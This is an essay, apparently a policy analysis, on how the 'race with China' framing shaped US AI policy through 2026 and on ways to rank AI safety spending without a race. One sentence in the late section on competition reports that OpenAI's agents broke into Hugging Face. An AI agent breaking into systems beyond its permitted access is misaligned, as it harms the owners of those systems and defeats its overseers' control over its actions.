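Mark Zuckerberg used the race argument against regulation in April 2018, after senators summoned him because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the law held back American work on features such as face recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". But in the same answer he accepted that companies should get special consent for such features. Congress passed no general privacy law that year, but it had never passed one before, so the warning may have made no difference.

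Defence companies wanted the government to spend more. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and Alex Karp of Palantir said that either America or its adversaries would own AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. This correlation doesn't show that the race framing caused the spending, since the Pentagon might have bought the same software because it was useful.

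The evidence is better for the chip controls of October 2022, because people and proposals can be traced as well as words. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, called for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission and had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford, was among the officials who then developed the controls. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces the key work to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. CSET therefore both measured the race framing and had alumni who acted on it.

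The government would probably have imposed some of the 2022 controls without a race framing, since the official justification included military uses of the chips, and a country can keep weapons technology from a rival without racing it. The framing may have mattered more to how far the controls went. The month before, national security adviser Jake Sullivan had spoken as though the country were in a race, saying that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips was no longer enough and that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible". *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls the 2022 rules a decisive shift because earlier restrictions had begun with particular firms, while these directly targeted the computing infrastructure behind frontier AI.

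Spending on enforcement did not match the rhetoric. *The Geopolitical Chessboard* reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo complained in December 2023 that the enforcement budget was "like the cost of a few fighter jets". A government that believed the country's survival depended on keeping chips from China would presumably have spent more.

### Lobbying against regulation

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky. When he mentioned a race in his veto message, he meant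 the race to regulate a young technology. Little in his explanation suggests that the warning about China was the reason for the veto.

In January 2025, on his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. But Trump had promised during the campaign to revoke it, long before R1 existed, so the race served to justify a decision he had already made.

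Companies used the same argument when the administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and linked it to every proposal, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes the submission's warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The July 2025 plan gave the industry much of what it had asked for, including fewer regulatory barriers and faster permits. But Trump had appointed Sacks and other investors who already favoured these policies, so the submissions may have changed little.

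The companies also put money into elections through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched one called Leading the Future in August 2025. It raised over $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. Meta launched two more. The money doesn't seem to have produced a compliant Congress. After the November 2026 elections, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), a blog post for the libertarian Cato Institute, described an appetite among members for "heavy-handed" AI regulation. Londono considered the likelihood of a presidential veto the main obstacle. The new Congress might have been even more eager to regulate without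 the super PACs, but nobody can tell from the result alone.

### Denying China chips and selling them

The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips to stay ahead, and the Trump administration has used the same race to justify selling some of them. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that, under a January 2026 rule, officials would no longer presume that they should refuse exports of the H200 and weaker chips to eligible buyers in China, but would consider each case under certain conditions.

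The Biden and Trump administrations defined winning differently. Several Biden officials worried that AGI might come soon and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. If they were right, every chip kept from China would help the United States. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near. For Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". By that definition, selling Nvidia chips to Chinese companies helps the United States win, because it makes them customers and gives them less reason to help build a Chinese alternative. Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in selling the chips, agrees with this argument.

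Supporters and critics of the chip export controls can also cite the same evidence. At a public debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund defended the controls by pointing to DeepSeek, whose chief executive had said that the company's main problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. But DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, which Nvidia had made for China to comply with earlier rules, so critics can cite the company as proof that Chinese companies adapt. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that poorly communicated controls have led other countries to push out American suppliers, even where local alternatives aren't ready.

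### An executive order called off, then signed

On 21 May 2026 the White House called off the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity about three hours before Trump was due to sign it. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that some of the invited executives were already on their way to Washington. Under the draft order, developers could voluntarily give security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic had limited the release of its Mythos model because it was so good at finding flaws in software, and officials wanted to see similar models early.

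Trump gave the race as his reason for postponing the signing of an executive order on AI. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). In the fuller quotation in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), he also mentioned jobs and said the order "could have been a blocker".

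Others gave different reasons. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Some of Nextgov's sources said that several chief executives couldn't attend. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, called Trump that morning. Sacks feared that voluntary testing would become a licensing system in practice, or that a later administration would make it compulsory, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Officials were also arguing over which agency should do the testing.

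Kahn and Semafor also reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied against the order. Musk denied it, writing that Trump had spoken to him only after deciding not to sign. Semafor's sources thought the industry's push had worked because it appealed to officials who already wanted to speed up AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic supported the order, even though they had at least as much reason as Meta or xAI to worry that a delay would let China catch up.

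Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a nearly identical order, though America's lead over China had presumably not changed much. In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Lennett (2026) found that the main difference was a shorter early-access period, cut from 90 days to 30. If Chinese models were about half a year behind, as most of VandeHei's experts thought, a company that used the full 90 days would have given up half its lead in released models, compared with about a sixth under the final order. The company could still have kept developing its next model in the meantime. The race argument may therefore have shortened the review by two months, but a president who simply disliked regulation would have wanted the same cut, and the published accounts don't show which motive mattered.

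The same framing appears in the order that Trump did sign. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) begins by crediting America's lead partly to its refusal to burden companies with regulation, and promises cybersecurity work that will enhance "both our national security and our global AI dominance". The draft he had rejected opened with the same line about regulation. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, admit that a 90-day review is a real drawback in a fast-moving race, but argue that the draft was about as mild an intervention as the government could make, since it was voluntary and explicitly ruled out licensing.

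### The second half of 2026

On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that the department did exactly what the executive order had promised not to do. However, the order said only that its section on testing created no licensing power, and export controls rest on other laws. The controls kept two of the country's best models off the market for more than two weeks, even though the United States says it is in a race.

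The Internet Governance Project sees this as a conflict between a safety narrative, in which the answer is to slow down together, and a race narrative, in which it is to speed up alone. The export controls fit both, since they kept a dangerous tool from foreigners and a valuable one from rivals. The project also calls Anthropic incoherent for wanting to deny China chips while its staff called for international agreement on the pace of AI. Those positions are awkward together but not contradictory. During the Cold War, the United States negotiated limits on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union while restricting the technology that American companies could sell there.

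In July 2026 the argument turned to open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", urging Washington not to restrict them, and over 100 companies signed it. Earlier that month the Republican congressman Brian Babin had written in *Trump sees the China threat* (2026) that the race against China depended on smart policy, not government control. Despite widespread concern about China, there was still no coherent plan. In August Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute complained that the country had ended up with "very arbitrary ad hoc governance" of AI, as quoted in the institute's *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI* (2026).

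When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump refused because of China, as he had in May. House Speaker Mike Johnson took a middle position, wanting "some guardrails, some safety measures" provided that America did not lose its edge, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thought significant safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident. In early October, Trump announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six technology companies and rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The following month, he said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails".

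Chip policy was still inconsistent at the end of the year. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule in November on remote access to advanced American AI technology. Remote access lets a company use chips in another country without importing them. During the same weeks, Trump supported the return of Huang, a leading critic of the controls, as head of Nvidia. In early December, Huang testified to Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. According to the article, Chinese companies and the Chinese military had $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips.

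### What the frame explains

By the end of 2026, Americans had used the race with China to argue both for and against at least three policies.

| Policy | Why winning requires it | Why winning rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping advanced chips from China | It slows the rival's progress | It costs American companies customers and encourages Chinese alternatives |
| Restricting open-weight models | Chinese companies are using them to catch up | An open ecosystem keeps America in the lead |
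| Government testing before release | Secure systems are part of dominance | Delay narrows the lead |

Both sides of the dispute over chip policy can use the race framing, so the framing can't explain which side wins. How winning the race was defined and who held office explain more. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that anyone in Washington can get something done by attaching the word "China" to it, but this is too strong, since opponents can use the word too.

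The frame may instead limit which arguments officials can use. Both sides of the chip dispute say their policy will help America win, and hardly anyone in government argues that coming second would be acceptable. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Yet Bessent was reportedly among the officials who took the risks of frontier models seriously and wanted Trump to sign the May order, and he was about to lead talks with China about AI. If even he defended safety in terms of American leadership, other officials probably felt some pressure to do the same.

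*US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that, at a hearing in June, members of both parties supported keeping America's lead. This agreement may help explain why some policies survived the change of president. Data centres and military use of AI are useful in almost any version of the race, and both administrations promoted them. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, finds that Biden's orders had already cleared the way for AI companies to expand their infrastructure. Policy on chip exports, which depends on what counts as winning, did change. But AI companies also lobbied for data centres and military contracts, so the race framing can't explain all of the continuity.

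The pressure to argue in terms of a race is weaker in electoral politics. In May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed a letter calling for the government to test and approve powerful models before release. The group that organised it campaigns for technology that serves humans instead of replacing them. Many voters worry about jobs, children and electricity bills, and a candidate can appeal to those worries without promising to beat China. Officials who work on national security every day probably find it harder to argue without the race framing.

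### Effects in China

American race talk may make it harder for people in China to argue for caution. Samm Sacks, a critic of the race framing, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the White House released its Action Plan in July 2025. Sacks reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance, made things very difficult for those in China who were advocating safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but the problem is real, because an official who proposes a slower release has to explain why China should hold back when the Americans have announced that they won't.

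Despite this difficulty, China's government later agreed to a dialogue with Washington about superintelligence, and the Party's theory journal published its warning about human survival, even though American politicians were still talking about winning. The advocates of guardrails might have got further in a calmer atmosphere, but outsiders can rarely see who lost an argument inside the Chinese government, or why.

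The chip controls had more visible effects than the talk of a race. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* concludes that they raised the cost and uncertainty of developing AI in China, and that Chinese developers responded by building models that need less computing power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. Even so, Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

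It is also hard to say which country influenced the other first. American alarm followed China's 2017 plan and led to export controls, which made China's efforts to produce its own chips more urgent. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, is among the critiques that blame the American approach for upending progress towards a global framework for AI safety. That may be right, but China had its own reasons to want independence from foreign suppliers and would probably have pursued it anyway, though more slowly.

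### Belief and self-interest

Many people who talk about a race stand to profit from it. Rendall and colleagues compare today's lobbying with earlier cases, studied by the political scientist Jack Snyder, in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. The profit motive is a good reason to ask for better evidence that China is racing, but it doesn't make the claim false, since that depends on what China is doing.

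Some speakers clearly believe what they say. Biden's officials were reportedly blunter about beating China in private, where they had less need to impress voters, than in public. David Sacks sees the contest with China as potentially existential, and he kept arguing this after leaving his post. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. That gives him a financial interest in the race continuing, but someone who sincerely expected a race would also have invested in chips and energy. Historians and political scientists with no AI companies to promote can believe in a race too. Ferguson thinks there are two races, constrained only by money and physical limits.

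Researchers who study the race story have interests of their own. Transformer, a publication that attacks the story, discloses in its article that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also once gave OpenAI $30 million and funded CSET and RAND, which helped to shape the Biden administration's thinking and to build the case for containing China that the race story supports. Funding is about as good a reason to be careful with the critics' account as with the companies', and both can be checked against what China has actually done with its chips.

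## Setting priorities without relying on a race

Researchers can test one claim about an AI race by checking what China does with its chips. Even if the claim is false, that wouldn't settle whether people should stop using the word "race", because it might still help explain, for example, why safety tests have to be ready before a dangerous model is.

### What race language is good for

Describing AI safety as a race gives policymakers a deadline to plan around. A minister told that interpretability research must succeed before AI models reach a certain level has to ask how long the research will take, while one told only that it is important could fund it this year or in five years. This benefit may be modest, since in the climate experiment by Flusberg and colleagues the race metaphor made people feel no more urgency than plain language did.

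Race language can also attract funding for safety work. The Federation of American Scientists wants the American government to invest in interpretability research, sign research agreements with experts in the field, and give interpretable AI priority in federal purchasing. It justifies these measures by appealing to American leadership, which might persuade a senator who would never vote for "AI safety". Ferguson describes two races partly to point out that nobody meaningfully regulates either of them.

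People also already know the word "race", so speakers don't have to explain it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the idea of "racing forward at all costs" absurd given the stakes. Two days later, Jacob Coxon said he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were racing to build self-improving superintelligence. But the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the race metaphor to argue that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". A listener who already believes in a race with China will probably find Bessent's argument easier to follow than Pachocki's or Coxon's.

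Even Verity Harding, a leading critic of the arms-race framing, recommends the space race as a model, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind who now runs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge, thinks the space race shows how diplomacy can turn a rivalry into a system of rules. Scott agrees in *Beyond the Space Race* that the race eventually led to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. But Scott also quotes a Trump administration space official who denied that space is a global commons, so officials can evidently draw opposite lessons from the same race.

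Race language is easiest to defend when it describes a race between a danger and a protection against it. This framing gives the listener no foreign opponent to fear, and a protection discovered in one country can help others.

### Which should come first

In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (2016), the cosmologist Max Tegmark describes a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. For most of history, people could develop that wisdom after the technology, as when they invented fire extinguishers after fire and seat belts after cars. With nuclear weapons, engineered organisms and very powerful AI, the first serious mistake might leave no chance to correct it, so the precautions have to come first. Tegmark recommends technical safety research, and social science to find incentives that stop people from harming one another when each acts in their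 own interest, as with overfishing.

This is good general advice, but it is hard to budget for, because nobody can say how much wisdom is enough. Tegmark's other advice has changed. The World (2017) quotes him as saying that trying to stop technology is impossible and that people should win the race instead. By 2025 he was promoting a public statement against racing to superintelligence. He invited the heads of America's leading AI companies to sign it, but none did.

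Amodei's race between interpretability and the power of AI models is narrower, which makes it more useful to a government. His 2025 essay starts from the belief that AI progress can't be stopped: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He recommends more interpretability research, laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, and export controls to gain time. He doesn't recommend a law requiring companies to examine their models with interpretability methods, because it wasn't yet clear what such a law should demand. He writes that all three of his measures are good ideas in their own right. If he is correct, a government can judge each one without knowing who is ahead, though his critics would dispute this for export controls.

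The essay also suggests how far the remedy had to go. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million recognisable concepts in a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so they had found about 3% at best. If the number doubled every year, reaching a billion would take about five years, and newer models would probably contain more. Partial knowledge is still useful. In one experiment, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

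In 2002, Bostrom proposed the principle of *differential technological development*, which holds that people should try to delay dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speed up the ones that protect against them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argued that it would be better for superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, since a superintelligence that worked could help people handle nanotechnology safely.

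Suppose nanotechnology and superintelligence each have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a successful superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has an 81% chance of surviving both. If superintelligence comes first, the chance of survival is 90%. But if developers had to rush to build superintelligence first, and rushing raised its risk above 19%, humanity would be safer with nanotechnology first.

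The order in which technologies arrive can also affect whether they protect anyone. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives the example of a missile shield. If the shield came before many countries had long-range missiles, it might make the missiles hardly worth building. If it came later, it could cancel an enemy's deterrent and tempt that enemy to strike before the shield was finished.

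The main difficulty with Bostrom's principle is that many technologies are both dangerous and protective. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, points out that designing viruses for gene therapy requires learning how viruses evade the immune system, which would also help someone designing a weapon. Individual projects are easier to sort than whole technologies. For example, a detector for new viruses is mostly protective, while an unrestricted model that designs them is much less so.

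### When slowing the danger is better than running faster

Speeding up work on a remedy is politically easier than slowing down a dangerous technology, because nobody has to stop doing anything. By Amodei's 2025 estimates, though, speeding up might not have been enough. Even if researchers had worked twice as fast, the "brain scan" for AI would have taken at least two and a half years, and he thought very powerful AI could arrive in one or two. By September 2026, with companies still racing, Amodei was asking the industry to slow down.

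Working faster on a remedy can backfire if the same work also brings the danger closer. Suppose a danger is four years away and the remedy six, leaving people unprotected for two years. Working 25% faster would finish the remedy in 4.8 years and reduce the gap to 0.8 years. But if that work also brought the danger forward by more than 1.2 years, the gap would be longer than the original two years.

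Nielsen thinks that much alignment research speeds up AI development. The techniques that make a model obey its developers also make it do what customers want, so companies sell more AI and develop it faster. He calls this kind of work "market-supplied safety", and companies have good reason to pay for it themselves. His argument suggests that public money should go first to protection that customers won't pay for, such as screening DNA orders, though it doesn't show that the harm from faster development outweighs the benefit of alignment research.

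Spending more money can't speed up some remedies by much. Nielsen notes that by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including fireproof materials and enforcement of building codes. People spent generations making buildings harder to burn, rather than making matches safe. If protection against AI requires the same kind of work on hospitals, power grids and laws, doubling the research budget will not halve the time it takes. Slowing the danger is then the better advice, especially if a single failure would be irreversible.

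The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed a slowdown of this kind in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a deal among the major powers that includes a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Companies would be open about everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders could check their work. The plan would spread progress that might otherwise take a year over perhaps a decade.

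Slowing the danger is worse advice if only the careful developers slow down, because the others then determine how quickly it develops. As the timing rule implies, slowing down is also a waste if safety doesn't improve in the meantime. This can happen because nobody uses the extra time, or because a complete halt keeps researchers from the powerful models they need to study.

### Racing to the top

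Amodei's essay also called for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be more responsible. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped to start one in 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise to introduce stricter safeguards whenever its models passed certain levels of capability. If this worked, competition between companies would improve safety, and no treaty would be necessary.

Anthropic's attempt to set an example with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have done so. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and some other companies now have similar filters. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require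 policies of this kind. But a company can publish a policy without making its models any safer, and companies that expected regulation had a reason to publish one regardless of what Anthropic did.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, and that the strictest security would probably require help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the old policy already allowed the company to weaken its safeguards if rivals didn't have equivalent ones. Anthropic kept its existing protections, but instead of promising strong safeguards that it might lower, it now promises weaker ones that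 it will raise if its rivals raise theirs or if it is clearly ahead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes some of the company's promises about "highly capable" models depend on its rivals. These are roughly models that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and no rival is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all its rivals with such models have strong safeguards, it will match those safeguards, delaying if necessary. If only one rival has a much better safeguard, and adopting it would burden Anthropic no more than it burdens the rival, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay.

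If every company adopted these rules, they could all end up with strong safeguards or all with weak ones, because each would be waiting for evidence about the others. The promise to match a single rival is weaker than the other two because it doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay anything. Matching could spread a better filter through the industry, but probably not a three-month pause for testing.

Events in the late summer and autumn of 2026 also suggest that competition on safety is weak. OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models after its agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer, and it later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. This shows that a company can slow down on its own, at least for a while. But both decisions followed a failure of OpenAI's own systems, and there is no sign that it acted because a rival had better safeguards. Coxon, who knew Anthropic from the inside,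 thought that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger but believed that Anthropic was trying its best.

A race to the top also needs an outside judge, since customers can't inspect a company's safeguards. Axios quotes the New York legislator Alex Bores, who accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. Williams and Freund similarly complain that Anthropic largely assesses its own work. The most useful result of the race to the top so far may be that companies' safety policies have given legislators a model to copy. Costly safeguards will probably need laws that apply to every company.

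### Describing AI without a race

The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Harding's project at Cambridge, brings together critics of the arms-race framing from diplomacy, economics and technology. Harding accepts that countries will compete over AI but warns that calling this an arms race encourages nationalism and sidelines countries such as Britain. The historian of war Lawrence Freedman describes how domestic pressures can lock states into a competition as much as real threats can. The project set out to challenge the framing, so the contributors' agreement is not evidence of a wider consensus. The anthology is more useful for the alternative framings it suggests.

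One alternative to the race framing is to treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that benefits countries when they use it well. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) notes that electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably, because people first had to find good uses for it. The essay suggests that what people see as a contest between nations may be American and Chinese companies competing for market share. Most countries will never build the best model, and the arms-race framing makes it seem that they can only choose which side to join. They could instead find out which foreign components they depend on, buy from local firms and enforce competition law. Vietnam, for example, supports its own flagship company, FPT, while forming partnerships abroad.

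This description leaves out the possibility that AI will be unlike electricity. The essay calls superintelligence next year "fanciful", and a government that accepted this would have no plan for it. Spreading AI widely also spreads its faults. If ten thousand hospitals adopt the same model, they all get any hidden flaw in it. Rivalry also sometimes leads governments to fund technology that everyone later shares. The internet and GPS, which Scott praises as products of global collaboration, both began as American military projects during the Cold War.

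Another option is to describe AI as a hazard that everyone shares. In the anthology, the British peer and entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox recommends aviation as a model, because the industry tests and reviews every new tool and has built a culture of safety over decades. By Nielsen's figures, airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years. Describing AI as a shared hazard makes it natural for rivals to share incident reports and safety methods, since an accident anywhere is bad for all of them.

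But aviation became safe partly by learning from crashes, a method Tegmark thinks people can't rely on with very powerful AI. Nielsen adds that markets reward safety when customers can see the harm and suffer it themselves, as passengers do. They reward it much less when the harm is slow or falls on other people, as with asbestos and carbon emissions. AI may do both kinds of harm.

Describing AI risk as a shared hazard also hides conflicts of interest. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) warns that a rival might cheat on an agreement, and that a country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader. These are good reasons to insist on inspections, but they don't show that inspections would fail. An AI system could also be safe for its owner and dangerous to everyone else, if the owner were a dictator or a doomsday cult.

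A third description is a portfolio of risks, in which AI, climate change and pandemics share one budget and extra money goes wherever it would do the most good. There doesn't have to be a winner, and a later danger can get more money than an earlier one. However, the calculation needs numbers for things nobody has measured, and it can make a moral judgement, such as how much worse extinction is than collapse, look technical. It also tends to treat the risks as independent, although an AI boom could change the climate and a climate shock could wreck an agreement on AI.

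### Dividing a budget

An invented example shows how a portfolio works. A government can spend a sum of money on either of two dangers. AI has a 5% chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 100 units, and the money would remove a fiftieth of that risk. Climate change has a 30% chance of causing a later disaster with a loss of 20 units, and the same sum would remove a twentieth of that risk. The gain from each option is the chance of the disaster, times the share of the risk that the money removes, times the loss.

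| Use of the money | Chance | Share removed | Loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 1/50 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Climate | 30% | 1/20 | 20 | 0.3 |
| AI, with a larger loss | 5% | 1/50 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

If the loss from the AI disaster is set at 100, the money does three times as much good if the government spends it on climate change, even though the AI disaster would come sooner and be five times as bad. The two are equal at a loss of 300, and at 1,000 AI comes first by a wide margin. Two people who agree on every date and probability could still disagree about the budget, because one might count only the people alive today and choose 100, while the other might also count future generations and choose 1,000.

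Arrival dates can change the inputs to the calculation through lead time, though they are not inputs themselves. If the AI disaster is three years away and the project to prevent it takes four, the money removes none of the risk, so the gain is zero however large the loss would be. If instead only the AI project is urgent, climate work would be just as effective in three years, and the government will have the same sum again by then, it should pay for AI now and climate work later. The total gain is then 0.4, even with the lower AI loss.

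With a larger budget, the government should usually spend some on each danger. Suppose it now has three such sums, the AI loss is 100, and each further sum spent on the same danger removes half as much risk as the one before. The first two sums should go to climate change, for gains of 0.3 and 0.15. The third would gain only 0.075 there but 0.1 if spent on AI, so it should go to AI, even though treating the two dangers as a race would suggest funding only the winner.

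### Questions to ask about a race claim

1. Who or what is racing, and does the speaker switch to a different race before recommending a policy?
2. Is there a finish line, a prize only for the first to reach it, an intention to get there and a way to tell who is ahead?
3. If the rival stopped tomorrow, would the speaker still want the same policy?
4. Is it better to hurry the protection or to slow the danger, and could hurrying the protection bring the danger closer?
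5. How long does the protection take, and when does work on it have to start?
6. How much harm would the next sum of money prevent here, and how much would it prevent elsewhere?
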